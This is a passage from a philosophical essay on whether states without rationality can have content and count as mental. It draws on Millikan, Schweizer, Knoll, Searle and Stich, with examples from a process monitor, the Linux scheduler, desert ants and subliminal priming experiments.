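| Skyrms | Most probably the payment process | Only if we add payoffs |
| Sloman (2005) | The payment process, if the shop's needs count | Yes, on that condition |

Millikan gives the clearest answer, and also explains why the kernel wasn't wrong. The monitor's stop routine is there to clear away an old copy of the payment program, so it can do its job only if 4711 belongs to that copy. The kernel's job is to deliver signals to whichever process has the number now, and it did. The same number can have different contents for the different parts of the system that use it, depending on what each part is for. This explains why the monitor seemed to treat the number as a name, which we couldn't explain before.

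Dretske faces the same problem as with the bacteria. The number's function may be to indicate which process is the payment program, in which case the number became wrong. Or its function may only be to indicate which process wrote the file, and that process was number 4711 when it did so. Dretske can't appeal to learning to choose between these two functions, because the monitor has never learned anything.

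On Shea's theory, the monitor barely qualifies for a task function because it sends the stop signal only when the time stamp is old. He allows that a computer's records can mean what a programmer intends. This gives the natural verdict, but it depends on someone who can reason. Millikan's answer also partly depends on such a person, since an engineer gave the stop routine its function.

The case would be different if the monitor had learned its job. Suppose the programmer had let it choose at random among numbers from several files, and had strengthened whichever choices got payments moving again. Suppose it also responded to customer complaints, not only to old time stamps. After a few months it would reliably use the number in this file, because using that number had cleared frozen copies of the payment program. Dretske and Shea would then both have grounds to say that the number was about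 the payment process and had become wrong. The programmer would have chosen what to reward but not given the number a meaning, and the monitor would still not reason.

### Whether rationality comes back

All these theories leave some contents indeterminate. Defenders of the rationality requirement would have a good reply if nothing except a norm of rationality could remove this indeterminacy.

Carolyn Price does use a norm of rationality, because she thinks, much as Davidson and Dennett do, that the point of ascribing content is to make behaviour reasonable. She discusses Paul Pietroski's story about imaginary creatures called kimu, which enjoy seeing red and climb a hill every morning to see the sunrise. The kimu have survived because this keeps them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn. On Millikan's theory, the state that makes them climb therefore means something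 like *fewer snorf this way*. Pietroski finds this absurd, because a kimu might never have seen a snorf and would happily run towards a red flag in the middle of a pack of them. Price sides with Millikan, arguing that avoiding snorf is a better reason to climb a hill than seeing red.

But Millikan doesn't need Price's argument, which isn't very strong anyway, since wanting to see something beautiful is a good reason to climb a hill. Millikan mentions snorf because avoiding them explains why kimu still exist. Neander can say that the state means *red* because kimu eyes evolved to detect red. Neither has to ask what it would be sensible for a kimu to think.

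Shea's requirement that the contents of a system's parts fit together might also introduce a norm. Subtracting one of *t* and *r* from the other makes sense if *t* is the position of the power source and *r* is the position of the device, but not if *r* is the brightness of the light. This requirement resembles Quine's principle of charity. But biologists make the same demand when they say that one part of the heart pumps blood and another stops it from flowing back. They want to explain how the parts together produce the result, and they don't think that hearts are rational. Dennett could call the device rational in his 1971 sense of being well designed, but requiring rationality in that sense doesn't conflict with these theories.

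Assuming that the frog is rational wouldn't help either, as Stich pointed out, because the flick of its tongue is sensible on every reading. David Papineau once held that only creatures with beliefs and desires have states with determinate contents, but he had given up this view by 2016. People can think about flies more precisely than frogs can, perhaps partly because they can reason. But the frog's state can have content without rationality even if that content isn't exact, as long as the state is sometimes definitely wrong. When a frog with brain damage snaps at an experimenter's hand, there is no fly, frog food or small dark thing there. If the frog's state describes anything in front of it, the state is wrong on all three readings.

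## Whether content explains anything in an automatic process

When a soprano's high note shatters a glass, the words she is singing have a meaning, but the glass would have broken whatever they meant. Dretske used this example to raise the worry that the content of a mental state might not explain behavior either. A frog's tongue shoots out because of the electrical state of some nerve cells. Even if that state is about flies, its content may not help explain why the tongue moves.

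The same worry applies to the scheduler, which would have made the same choices if the charged times had been records of rainfall. A theory of content could be right about what the numbers mean without giving us any reason to mention that meaning when explaining what the scheduler does.

### Rules that don't mention meaning

Schweizer argues in *Cognitive Computation sans Representation* that content plays no role in any computation. Alan Turing described computation as following rules such as "if you are in state 3 and read a 1, print a 0 and go to state 5". A person can follow such rules without knowing what the symbols stand for, and a machine can follow them even if the symbols stand for nothing. Sloman's circuit computes AND if 1 means "true" and OR if 1 means "false", but it works the same way under either interpretation. Schweizer uses a similar example and concludes that outside observers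 add the meaning.

According to Schweizer, the theory that thinking is computation can explain intelligence without assuming that something inside the mind is already intelligent, and he sees this as a strength. Dennett calls that assumption a loan of intelligence. Rules like Turing's don't need it, because whatever reads the symbols doesn't have to understand them. If we then insist that the symbols also have content, Schweizer says, we bring back a little reader who understands them, even though the process works without one.

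Schweizer argues that things outside a machine affect what it does only by changing something inside it, as when hot sunshine affects a program on a laptop. This is his answer to the objection that a state's content can depend on outside things that affect the machine. His point is a problem for theories that tie content to history. On Millikan's theory, the records of the accidental copy of Linux's scheduler are about nothing, but whatever explains how the copy shares out the processor should also explain how the original does.

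Brains contain structures that track the world. To hold the eyes in position, for example, the brain has to turn signals about how fast they are moving into signals about where they are pointing. If they move at 20 degrees a second for half a second, the position signal should change by 10 degrees. Researchers knew that the brain must do this calculation before they found the mechanism. Schweizer accepts all of this, but he thinks that calling the signal a "representation" of eye position is just shorthand for saying that the signal matches the position.

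He recognizes that his argument applies to people as much as to machines, since he thinks the human mind is "pure syntax all the way down". So anyone who thinks people's beliefs explain what they do must reject some part of the argument, and can't then use it against the monitor's entry "stopped". To treat people and the monitor differently, we need to know where content starts to explain something.

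### Relays, maps and sums

In *Representation Reconsidered* (2007), William Ramsey asks anyone who calls a state a representation to say what job it does *as a representation*, beyond passing on a cause. When someone pulls the trigger of a gun, the firing pin moves and sets off the cartridge. The pin's movement reliably indicates that someone has pulled the trigger, and the pin is there to pass that movement on, but nobody thinks it represents the trigger. Ramsey argues that many brain states that scientists call representations, such as a cell that fires when an edge appears, may be relays of this sort.

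A map does better. Suppose a warehouse robot navigates by tracing a route on a stored floor plan. It reaches the right shelf because the plan's layout matches the warehouse's, so the plan helps by standing in for the warehouse. By this test, the monitor's entry looks like a firing pin, because it only connects an old time stamp to a restart. The charged times are a little more like a map, because the scheduler relies on their order matching the order in which the processes have used up their shares. But Knoll thinks that even maps don't settle the matter, since we can explain the robot's success by the match between the layouts without adding that the plan is *correct*.

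Frances Egan's position, most recently in *Deflating Mental Representation* (2025), lies between Schweizer's and the view that content does real explanatory work. She thinks that a computational theory describes a mechanism by the mathematical function it computes. In David Marr's theory of vision, an early stage smooths the image and then calculates how sharply the *change* in brightness is itself changing. Leaving out the smoothing, suppose that six neighbouring points have these brightnesses:

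10, 10, 10, 50, 50, 50

For each of the four inner points, add the brightnesses of its two neighbours and subtract twice its own:

0, 40, −40, 0

The result switches from positive to negative exactly where the brightness jumps. In ordinary scenes, such jumps often occur at the edges of objects, so we say that the mechanism detects edges. Egan holds that the sum is part of the theory, but that "edge" belongs to a gloss we add to connect the sum to our original question of how people see. The same mechanism would compute the same function if someone connected it to a microphone, though it would then have no edges to detect.

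We can describe the scheduler in this way too. The formula for lag describes what it computes, and "fair share" is the gloss. We need the gloss if our question is how Linux shares the processor fairly. Someone who knew only the formula could predict every choice the scheduler made and still not have answered that question. Egan can agree, because she thinks that glosses are useful, that their usefulness depends on what we are asking, and that facts about the surroundings limit which ones are suitable.

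### Where Knoll draws the line

Knoll thinks that content explains some processes and not others. He argues that we don't need it if we can describe everything a process does, and would do in other circumstances, using only the stimuli that reach its surface and the computations that follow. Some processes can't be described this way because almost any information might lead them to revise their states. Knoll calls these processes "isotropic" and argues that we need content to explain them.

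The bacteria with tiny magnets are an easy case, because the magnetic field at the cell explains all their movements, including the fatal one towards a bar magnet. A woman walking north is a harder case, because she may have looked at a compass, the stars or the moss on some trees. These produce patterns of light on her eyes that have nothing in common, but they all give her information about which way is north.

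A slime mould can get around a U-shaped barrier to reach sugar. It moves into the U, explores the bottom, then comes out and goes round. The mould leaves slime behind it and tends to avoid that slime, so it moves away from places where it has been. Researchers have described this behaviour as a spatial "memory", but the chemicals touching the mould's surface are enough to explain the route.

Knoll says the same about a desert ant that wanders around until it finds food and then walks straight home. If it has gone 3 metres east and 4 metres north, it will walk 5 metres southwest. On a simplified account that Knoll borrows from the philosopher Tyler Burge, one set of states in the ant changes with each step and another changes with the direction of polarized light. The ant combines them in a way that matches the addition of distances and directions. Knoll imagines turning the ant on its back,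 moving its legs and shining suitable light at its eyes. When we put it down, it should take the walk that fits those stimuli, though it hasn't been anywhere. So we can predict its path without saying that any of its states is about distance.

Burge agrees about the ant. In *Origins of Objectivity* (2010), he holds that representation begins with perceptual constancies, which let an animal perceive a thing as unchanged while its effects on the senses vary. For example, a sheet of paper half in shadow still looks white all over, although much less light reaches the eye from the shaded half. The visual system can separate colour from lighting partly because surface colour usually changes sharply, while lighting usually changes gradually. Burge thinks we can't explain this process without mentioning states that represent the surface accurately or inaccurately.

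Knoll replies that the process only has to put sharp changes in one class and gradual changes in another. In normal surroundings, this will usually separate differences in colour from differences in lighting. A shadow with a very sharp edge might fool us, but the mechanism would still be following the same rule. Burge didn't think the ant's states need content just because they vary with distance, and Knoll can't find anything more in the case of the paper.

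This is a good objection to Burge's argument, but the two cases aren't quite alike. The constancy produces the same state in response to many different patterns of light because those patterns usually come from the same kind of surface. To explain why the visual system groups these patterns together, we have to mention the surface. Knoll can answer that the surface explains how the system came to have its rule, not how the rule works.

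### A calculation with water

Many psychologists think that vision weighs probabilities, which sounds more like reasoning. To work out the colour of a surface, the visual system has to allow for the colour of the light falling on it. One model does this using Bayes's rule. For each kind of light, it multiplies how common that light is by how likely the eye's response would be in that light, then compares the results.

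Knoll describes a set of water tubes that does the same thing. There is one tube for each possible light. When light reaches the eye, a pump puts water in each tube, and a fixed proportion of it then leaks out:

| Possible light | Water pumped in | Proportion that stays | Water left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violet | 0.9 | 1% | 0.009 |
| White | 0.9 | 90% | 0.81 |
| Green | 0.2 | 5% | 0.01 |

The eye's response would be equally likely in violet and white light, but white light is far more common, so the tube for white ends up with the most water. The amounts of water match the quantities in Bayes's rule, but nothing in the tubes has to represent a probability. Knoll's point is that the match between a system's states and the formula already explains how the system gets its results, whatever it is made of. Knoll is not arguing that anything built out of pipes must lack content.

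Rescorla objects that this leaves out how such a system learns. People usually see shapes as if the light came from above, but this assumption can change if they repeatedly touch objects that don't fit it. A natural explanation is that the visual system now represents light from above as less likely. Knoll responds by adding springs to his tubes. The water left in a tube stiffens the spring that controls its leak, so a tube that often ends up full will keep more water next time. After long exposure to red light, the system would favour red without any state that represents how common red light is. He admits this is a made-up story, and he leaves open whether the experiments on touch need an explanation in terms of content.

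An analyst working out the colour of an object in a satellite photograph might use the same formula as the automatic process, but she could change her probabilities after reading an article about daylight, hearing that the area has red soil, or learning that the camera is faulty. Nobody could list in advance everything that might change her mind. The common feature of these things is that they bear on her beliefs about the light, so we have to mention those beliefs to explain what she does.

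### Bees, speech sounds and crumpled shirts

Knoll also attributes content to honeybees. In an experiment by Randolf Menzel and colleagues, bees found their way back to the hive after the researchers carried them in the dark to arbitrary places nearby. The bees often set off in the direction they had been flying when caught, and then corrected their course. They couldn't have found the hive by adding up the outward journey, as the ant does, and they had probably never flown home from most of those places. Knoll concludes that a wide range of views can lead a bee to the same state, and that the only general description of this state is that it is about the hive.

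Knoll's most useful example here is phonology, the processing of speech sounds. The "d" in "deep" and the "d" in "doom" sound rather different, and speakers move their mouths differently to make them. Knoll argues that neither the sounds nor the movements can define the states of the phonological system, so we have to identify those states by what they represent. Phonology is a module, a specialized mechanism within the mind, but he thinks it is open to enough outside information to need content. Listeners don't decide to hear a "d" or weigh reasons for doing so, so if he is right, content can help explain an automatic process.

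Knoll asks which processes we can explain without content. He says explicitly that a state may have content even where that content explains nothing, so the ant and the scheduler could still have states that are about things. He therefore does not bring back the rationality requirement, although being open to information of any kind may sound like being reasonable.

His line is also less sharp than it looks. A bee's brain is finite, so the stimuli that would send it home could presumably be listed, though the list would be enormous. Knoll replies that we should consider what a system could do in principle, apart from limits such as memory. This works fairly well for the analyst, but it is hard to say what a bee could do in principle, and the answer may depend on how we have already chosen to describe the bee.

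Fodor drew a similar line in *Why Paramecia Don't Have Mental Representations* (1986). A paramecium is a single-celled animal that responds to things like light, and laws of nature connect the light to the animal's movements. People can also respond to the fact that something is a crumpled shirt. There are no laws of nature about crumpled shirts, so we can't recognize one just by having a part that reacts to them, as a paramecium reacts to light. Fodor thought we must infer that something is a crumpled shirt from its other properties, and that this inference requires mental representations.

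Fodor's test gives an odd result for computers. There is no law of nature about overdue time stamps, but the shop's monitor detects them by a single subtraction. Fodor could reply that the monitor responds only to voltages, which people arranged to correspond to overdue time stamps. The crucial question would then be how a system comes to respond to such a property, and Knoll's contrast between fixed and open-ended sets of stimuli addresses that question more directly.

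### Numbers that nobody noticed

Psychologists have tested whether meaning affects automatic responses by showing people words or numbers too briefly for them to notice. Stanislas Dehaene and colleagues published the best-known experiment in 1998. Participants pressed one key if a number was larger than 5 and another if it was smaller. Before each number, another number, called the prime, appeared for 43 milliseconds. Strings of random letters before and after the prime hid it so well that participants couldn't reliably detect it.

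Participants responded about 24 milliseconds faster when the hidden prime and the number they were responding to were on the same side of 5. *Unconscious Integration of Categorical Relationship of Two Subliminal Numbers* reports that this happened whether the numbers appeared as digits or as words. A hidden "NINE" could therefore speed up the response to a 6, though the two look nothing alike. According to *The Flexibility of Nonconsciously Deployed Cognitive Processes*, Dehaene and colleagues thought that participants consciously prepared to follow the instructions and then unconsciously applied them to the prime as well.

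However, the hidden numbers were also numbers that participants had to classify. After pressing the "larger" key for "NINE" many times, a participant might have linked that string of letters directly to that key. The hidden word could then affect the response without anything in the participant representing nine as larger than 5.

Richard Abrams and Anthony Greenwald showed in 2000 that links like this can be strong enough to outweigh a word's meaning. After participants had repeatedly classified "smut" and "bile" as unpleasant, a hidden "smile" affected them as an unpleasant word would. After they had practiced classifying "tulip" and "humor" as pleasant, a hidden "tumor" had the effect of a pleasant word. The participants had apparently learned to respond to fragments of the words they practiced.

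To exclude such links, researchers need hidden words that participants haven't practised. Lionel Naccache and Dehaene found an effect for numbers that appeared only as primes. But this task uses only eight digits, and Wilfried Kunde and colleagues suggested in 2003 that participants might prepare a response to each one in advance. It is hard to see how anyone could do that for every pleasant and unpleasant word in the language.

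The effects are weaker for unpractised words. *Degree and Complexity of Non-conscious Emotional Information Processing*, a review of these experiments, describes an early one in which 9 of 12 participants showed an effect in the right direction. At least nine would do so by chance about 7% of the time, so this is poor evidence. The most rigorous series in the review found effects in three experiments that used unpractised words and controlled for learned fragments. But the review still calls the evidence from unpractised words less convincing than the evidence from practised ones.

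Markus Kiefer measured how a hidden word affected responses to a related word, without asking people to sort words by meaning. He also recorded the N400, a brain signal sensitive to meaning. *Top-down modulation of unconscious 'automatic' processes* reports that the effects weren't larger in people who were better at identifying the hidden words, which counts against the suspicion that some participants had seen them. But these effects aren't automatic in every sense, because in experiments described in *Specifying attentional top-down influences on subsequent unconscious semantic processing*, they depended on how much attention a previous task had left available.

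The experiments on unpractised words come close to testing Knoll's view. If a process responds only to a fixed set of practised shapes, we can explain its responses by listing those shapes, without mentioning meaning. If it also responds suitably to words that are new to the task, we have a reason to group those words by meaning.

### A podcast during surgery

People under general anaesthesia can't prepare for a task. Researchers recorded individual cells in the hippocampus, a brain area important for memory, while a podcast played during patients' epilepsy surgery. *Learning and language in the unconscious human hippocampus* (Katlowitz, Shah and colleagues, 2025) describes the first two patients who heard speech, one of whom heard about 3,000 words and the other about 1,600.

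The researchers gave each word a position in a mathematical space where words with similar meanings are close together. In this space "dog" is 1.8 units from "cat" and 2.5 from "pen". They used each word's position to predict how strongly a cell would respond to that word. The average correlation between predicted and actual responses was 0.46. But common words occurred many times, so a cell might have been responding to the sound of a familiar word. When the researchers used each word only once, the correlation fell to 0.17. A correlation of 0.46 accounts for about 21% of the variation in a cell's responses, and a correlation of 0.17 for about 3%. Much of the original result may therefore have come from repetition, but 84% of the cells that the researchers could test still showed an effect.

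Katlowitz and colleagues also sorted the words into 12 categories of meaning. A program that used the cells' activity to judge whether a word belonged to a given category was right about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The activity also carried some information about words the patient hadn't heard yet. The researchers took this as evidence of prediction, and as a reason to think the cells weren't just responding to the sound of the current word.

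In the published reports on *Plasticity and Language in the Anesthetized Human Hippocampus* (2026), the final version of the study, one referee objected that speech may contain hidden regularities. If speakers tend to pause longer after nouns than after verbs, for example, cells that responded to the timing of the sounds would seem to respond to grammar. The researchers then added two more anaesthetized patients and ten awake ones, whose results were similar. This makes it less likely that the first results were a fluke, but it doesn't rule out the referee's explanation, because awake patients hear the same pauses. Another referee was surprised that upcoming words seemed easier to predict from the anaesthetized patients' cells than from those of awake patients.

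The patients didn't remember the podcast, though *Cellular and Microcircuit Mechanisms of Anesthetic Disruption of Conscious-State Organization* warns that people may have experiences under anaesthesia and forget them. It matters more here whether anything in the brain used the differences in activity that the researchers found. A program that sorts words using the activity of hippocampal cells shows only that the information is there, as information about a tree's age is in its rings.

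An experiment on sleepers provides some evidence that an automatic process can use content. In *Episodic long-term memory formation during slow-wave sleep*, researchers played made-up words together with translations to people in deep sleep. The sleepers could later retrieve the pairings at better than chance when the timing had been right. The researchers concluded that the sleepers must have understood the translations while asleep. But the sleepers might have stored a link between two sounds and understood the translation only after waking.

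### What would show that meaning matters

Meaning, form and learned association often predict the same response, so a good experiment has to separate them. Suppose that people have practised classifying some words as pleasant or unpleasant, and that we then show them a hidden prime:

| Hidden prime | If meaning explains the effect | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| A new word that means the same as a practised one but looks different | Same effect as the practised word | No effect |
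| A new word that looks like a practised one but has the opposite meaning | Opposite effect | Same effect as the practised word |
| A picture of something pleasant, after practice with words only | Effect of a pleasant word | No effect |

No single row would be enough, since people may have formed associations long before the experiment. But if the effects followed meaning across many new words, pictures and spoken sentences, they would be very hard to explain by a list of learned links. A better test would be to change the brain state that seems to carry the meaning and see whether people's responses changed to suit the new meaning. This is rarely possible in people, though researchers can do it in artificial neural networks.

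Even perfect results wouldn't refute Schweizer, because he and the psychologists mean different things by "form". For a psychologist, the form of "NINE" is the shape of the letters, so an effect that also occurs with the digit 9 isn't due to form. For Schweizer, the brain state that "NINE" and 9 both produce has its own form, which causes the response. The experiments can show that an automatic process sorts stimuli by meaning, but they leave open whether the content of the resulting state explains anything.

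### Why the ant missed its nest

Defenders of content often say that only content can explain why a system succeeds or fails. The form of its states may explain how it moves, but success depends on how those states relate to the world. Shea uses this reasoning to explain why his recharging device sometimes stops short of the power source.

In 2006 Matthias Wittlinger and colleagues let some desert ants walk 10 metres to food and then glued stilts to their legs. On the way home, the ants went about 5 metres too far before they started to search for the nest. We could say that they misjudged the distance, or that they took about as many steps as on the way out but each step was longer. The second explanation doesn't mention content, yet it predicts roughly how far they would overshoot, so content isn't the only thing that can explain errors.

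Content may still explain something that the number of steps doesn't. An ant might also miss its nest because an experimenter moved the ant before it set off. Its steps would then be the usual length, so the two failures have different causes. In both, the ant's state fits a nest in one place, but the nest is somewhere else. Knoll would say that the state usually corresponds to the nest's position but didn't this time. But to say that it didn't, we have to know which position goes with that state, and this is very close to saying what the state is about.

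Schweizer and Egan can accept this and reply that *we* match states with positions, because we are interested in whether the ant gets home. But the ant also has an interest in getting home, since it will die in the heat if it doesn't. Sloman starts with needs for this reason, and it gives us grounds to prefer a matching that explains how the ant survives over one that merely fits its movements.

Knoll asks for more, because he thinks content can explain how a system works only if a state's correctness makes a difference to the system itself and not just to people who study it. The monitor fails this test on the night of the disk fault, because it treats the false entry "stopped" exactly as it would treat a true one. If the monitor also checked the bank's records and corrected the entry whenever payments were still arriving, an error in the entry would usually affect what the monitor did next,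 though the monitor still wouldn't weigh any reasons. Schweizer would say, correctly, that the monitor was only comparing two stored values, but the comparison helps the shop only because both values bear on whether the payment program is running.

The rationality requirement could be false even if the content of arational states explained nothing. But the claim that such states are mental depends on the role their content plays.

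## From having content to being mental

Franz Brentano claimed in 1874 that every mental phenomenon is directed at something and that no physical phenomenon is. People hope for things and get angry about things, but a stone isn't about anything. If Brentano was right, any state with content is mental. An operating system's record of a process would then be mental if it really was about the process.

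Brentano claimed that every mental state is about something and that nothing outside the mind is. Some people doubt the first claim, since a person can feel gloomy without feeling gloomy about anything. But the argument about machines depends only on the second, which seems even easier to refute.

### Books, hares and hay fever

A biography of Napoleon is about Napoleon and may get his height wrong, but the book is not mental. Brentano's defenders reply that a book has only *derived* content, which it gets from the people who write and read it. A belief has *original* content, which doesn't depend on an outside interpreter. Something must have original content, because otherwise every interpreter would need another interpreter. The defenders can therefore narrow their claim to say that only mental states have original content. Tree rings are not a counterexample, because they carry information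 but have neither kind of content.

Genes are a harder case. Sloman counts reproduction as information processing because it uses information about the organism's design, and genes did this long before anyone could interpret them. Suppose a hare's genes turn its coat white when the days get shorter. If the snow comes late, foxes can easily see the white hare against the brown ground. On Millikan's theory, a signal means whatever has to be true for the response to it to work. So the genes seem to represent that there is snow when the days are short, which is false this year. But the hare had these genes when it was a fertilised egg, and nobody thinks the egg had a mistaken thought about winter.

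Requiring a mental state to change with the circumstances, as the kernel's records do, would exclude genes but not the immune system. After a measles infection, some immune cells keep a lasting trace of the virus and respond quickly if it returns. In hay fever, the immune system reacts to pollen much as it would to a parasite, which looks like a mistake. Few people would call hay fever a mental process. Either theories like Millikan's attribute content to too many things, or a state can have original content and control what happens next without being mental. Either possibility is a problem for any attempt to show that the kernel's records are mental just by showing that they have content.

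### The Chinese room

In 1980 the philosopher John Searle argued that running a program can't give a computer any original content. He imagined himself in a room, with people outside passing in sheets of Chinese writing. He can't read Chinese, but a rulebook in English tells him which shapes to write in response. If the rulebook is good enough, his answers are as good as a Chinese speaker's, and the people outside think that someone in the room understands Chinese. But Searle understands none of it, and the symbols have meaning only for the people outside. A computer running the rulebook as a program would only be following the same rules, so Searle concluded that the program couldn't make it understand Chinese either.

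In *Notes for Chinese Room symposium* (1990), McCarthy quotes Searle, who describes his target as the view that "the right sort of program with right inputs and outputs" is enough for having mental states.

Many critics replied that Searle is only one part of the room, and that the room as a whole might understand Chinese. Searle answered that he could memorize the rulebook and work outdoors. He would then be the whole system, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. The critics can say that his head would contain a second system that understood Chinese without his knowing it, but they need some independent reason to believe this.

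Sloman agrees with Searle that it matters how a system produces its behaviour, but he thinks Searle attacks only the extreme view that *every* way of running a suitable program would produce understanding. He also argues that a person carrying out millions of steps by hand would get tired, bored or uncooperative, so we couldn't rely on the Chinese room as we rely on a Chinese speaker. This is true, but Searle still wouldn't understand Chinese if he never got tired or bored and always cooperated.

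Sloman's better reply is that a working computer, unlike a filing cabinet, uses its records itself. Suppose one of the rules in the Chinese room is "Copy the third symbol from the sheet in drawer 7". Nothing in the room connects the Chinese word for "rice" with rice, but "drawer 7" leads to a particular drawer, and the procedure goes wrong if someone has swapped two drawers. The kernel's records are like "drawer 7" because they concern processes and memory inside the computer. The Chinese room is therefore a better argument against a program that answers questions about restaurants than against Linux.

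Searle also says that a simulation of thinking needn't involve any thinking, just as a simulated storm leaves nobody wet. But Linux actually shares out a processor's time rather than simulating this.

Searle could answer that "drawer 7" has meaning only because he reads English, and that if a motor replaced him, the number would just cause a drawer to open. But this answer would apply to any mechanism, whether or not it ran a program. It assumes that a symbol can't mean anything to a system unless someone in the system consciously understands it, and the Chinese room thought experiment doesn't show that.

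### Whose needs the records serve

Sloman's later work makes it harder to count processes in computers as mental. In a note to their 2005 chapter, Sloman, Chrisley and Scheutz say that artefacts without needs of their own are information-users only in a derivative sense. A thermostat seems to be one of these, since it loses nothing if the room gets cold. The case of an operating system is less clear.

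The answer may depend on the record. The kernel keeps a list of the areas of memory it is using. If this list is wrong, the kernel may write a user's photo over its own data and crash. So the list serves a need of the kernel in Sloman's sense, which is only something a system must have to keep working. If the charged times were all wrong, by contrast, music would stutter and users would complain, but the kernel would probably keep running. The charged times mainly serve the needs of the computer's users.

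I think the Linux kernel has a few needs of its own, but very minimal ones, because it can't find its own electricity, replace a broken part or do much else to stay in existence. Someone might object that even the memory list serves people in the end. When Linux detects certain serious faults in its own workings, it stops the whole machine (a "kernel panic"), because carrying on could damage people's files. Its designers cared about keeping it running only as a means to something else. But a honeybee that stings a mammal usually dies defending the hive, and we don't conclude that the bee's need for food isn't its own.

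Derived needs also don't imply derived content. People bred sheepdogs to serve farmers, but if a dog chases a white rock because it mistakes it for a sheep, the mistake doesn't depend on how the farmer interprets the dog's behavior. Likewise, the kernel's memory list could have original content even if all the kernel's needs come from its designers.

### Searle's connection principle

Searle wouldn't accept this, because he thinks original content requires at least the possibility of consciousness. According to his "connection principle" (Searle 1990, *Consciousness, explanatory inversion, and cognitive science*), an unconscious state is mental only if it could, in principle, become conscious. By this standard, your belief that Paris is in France is mental even while you are thinking about lunch, because a question about France would bring it to mind. Nothing you do will bring to mind the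 way your brain compares the images from your two eyes, so that process doesn't count as mental.

In *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992), Searle counts a state's content as genuine if memory, prompting or attention could make the state conscious, according to a review in the London Review of Books. On his view, other states have only "as if" content, in the way a dry lawn behaves as if it were thirsty.

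Searle's main argument depends on what he calls "aspectual shape", which means that a mental state presents its object in one way and not another. A child can want water without wanting H₂O, because she has never heard of H₂O. In outline, he argues as follows:

1. Every mental state presents its object under some aspect.
2. Facts about a person's cells and behaviour can't settle which aspect this is, since whatever responds to water also responds to H₂O.
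3. Only consciousness can settle it.
4. So an unconscious state has an aspect only if it can produce a conscious state that has one.

If this is right, theories of vision and language that describe deeply unconscious rules need the kind of revision that Darwin brought to biology. We used to say that a plant turns its leaves towards the sun in order to get light. Now we say that a chemical process turns the leaves, and that plants with this process left more offspring. Searle wants psychologists to say that a brain mechanism produces a useful pattern in what we see, without the brain following any unconscious rule.

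Fodor and Lepore, in *What Is The Connection Principle?*, object that Searle's only argument is that he can't think of anything except potential consciousness that would distinguish original content from an imitation. Dretske, Millikan and Shea have proposed alternatives. Their theories may be wrong, but Searle has to show this before he can claim that potential consciousness is the only candidate.

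The mix-up over process 4711 also counts against the claim that only consciousness can settle a state's aspect. The kernel used that number for whichever process had it at the time, whereas the monitor used it for one particular process. While the payment program was running, they picked out the same process in two different ways. After the program crashed, the difference determined whether ending the backup was a mistake. Searle would say that the difference exists only for us, who are conscious of it, but he would then be using his conclusion to defend his premise.

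The words "in principle" are also a problem. Suppose surgeons could connect the cells that compare the two eyes' images to whatever makes states conscious, so that people became aware of the comparison. If this is enough to make a state accessible in principle, nearly anything in the brain might qualify. If it isn't, Searle needs to specify which changes to the brain are allowed.

In *Consciousness and accessibility*, Block doubts that many cognitive scientists care whether deeply unconscious states count as mental. He is probably right, because a theory of vision makes the same predictions whether or not we call the states it describes mental. But this doesn't settle whether those states are mental.

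### Stich's states below belief

Stich (1978), in *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States*, describes an experiment by Béla Julesz on how people see depth. Each eye sees a square of 10,000 cells, filled at random with black and white dots. If the two squares are identical, they look flat. If Julesz moves a patch of dots sideways in one of them, the patch appears in front of the rest or behind it. People can say that the patch stands out, but not why. Something in the visual system must have registered the displacement, though nobody in the experiment had any belief about it.

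Stich calls such states "subdoxastic". They help cause beliefs but differ from them in two ways. People normally have conscious access to their beliefs and can report them if asked. Beliefs are also "inferentially promiscuous", meaning that almost any belief can combine with others to lead to almost any further belief.

The stored rules of a person's grammar illustrate the second difference. Suppose your brain uses a rule to understand sentences, and you believe that if this rule is part of English, the linguist Noam Chomsky is mistaken. You won't conclude that Chomsky is mistaken, because the stored rule can't combine with your belief. A linguist who shared your belief and also believed the rule was part of English could draw the conclusion at once.

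Stich's hardest case comes from experiments in which men looked at two almost identical photographs of a woman. They found her more attractive in the one retouched to enlarge her pupils, but they generally couldn't say what the difference was. If asked about the pupils, some might have noticed, so the state that registered pupil size was close to being accessible. Stich still thinks it wasn't a belief, because it was isolated from their beliefs. A man who also believed that the woman's earlobes looked bigger in that photograph would not have concluded that several of her features were bigger.

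By these standards, the kernel's records are not beliefs. The kernel can print them, but nobody thinks that printing a number makes the kernel aware of it. The time charged to a process can also influence only a few calculations about which process runs next.

But Stich offers a test for *belief*, not for being mental, and he calls subdoxastic states "psychological" throughout. Someone who thinks the kernel's records are mental might therefore count them as subdoxastic. However, subdoxastic states by definition help to produce beliefs, and the records don't lead to any beliefs of the kernel's own. If helping to produce beliefs is what makes early vision psychological, the records don't qualify.

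The philosopher Gilbert Harman wanted to extend the word "belief". He argued that perception involves inference, that only beliefs can take part in inference, and that even retinal stimulation must therefore be a kind of belief. Stich agrees that perception may involve inference but concludes that some inferences involve states that aren't beliefs. He also points out that if we followed Harman, we would need a new word for the states we now call beliefs, because they would still work differently from the states Harman wants to add.

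A post on the Brains blog, also called *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States*, raises a difficulty with a case that has only one of the two marks of belief. Suppose you became conscious of the stored grammatical rule and would sincerely judge it correct. You also believe that if the rule is correct, Chomsky is mistaken, but you have no tendency to conclude that he is. You have access to the rule, but it is still isolated from your beliefs. I would say that you believe the rule and are being unreasonable about Chomsky, which suggests that access matters more than integration. But we can't ask a bee what it is aware of, so for animals we may have to rely on integration alone.

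### McDowell on parts and wholes

When you look at a tree, it is you who sees it, not your visual cortex. In 1969 Dennett distinguished the "personal" level, where we describe what people see and think, from the "subpersonal" level of brains and nervous systems. The philosopher John McDowell thinks only whole people and animals have states that are really about the world. He accepts that scientists have good reason to describe a part of the brain as if it received a message and passed it on, but he holds that such a part has only "as if" content. A frog can be in touch with the flies around it, whereas the cells in its brain only get signals from other cells.

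If McDowell is right, early vision has no real content, so content can't make it mental. He would have even less reason to think that the kernel's records are about anything, because the kernel isn't part of an animal.

In *Personal/Subpersonal Distinction Revisited*, Dänzer argues that the personal/subpersonal distinction should be "thin", meaning it shouldn't include any disputed views about the mind. It would then sort descriptions into those about a person and those about a person's parts, and leave open whether the parts have real content. McDowell could still be right that they don't, but he would need an argument that doesn't rely on the distinction.

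Some mental states are also hard to assign to either level. A good typist can type the letter V but may be unable to say where it is on the keyboard. Drayson explains in *The fragmented mind* that when a person can't put a state's content into words, some philosophers assign the content to the person and others to a subpersonal part. If both are reasonable ways to understand an implicit *mental* state, "subpersonal" can't simply mean "not mental".

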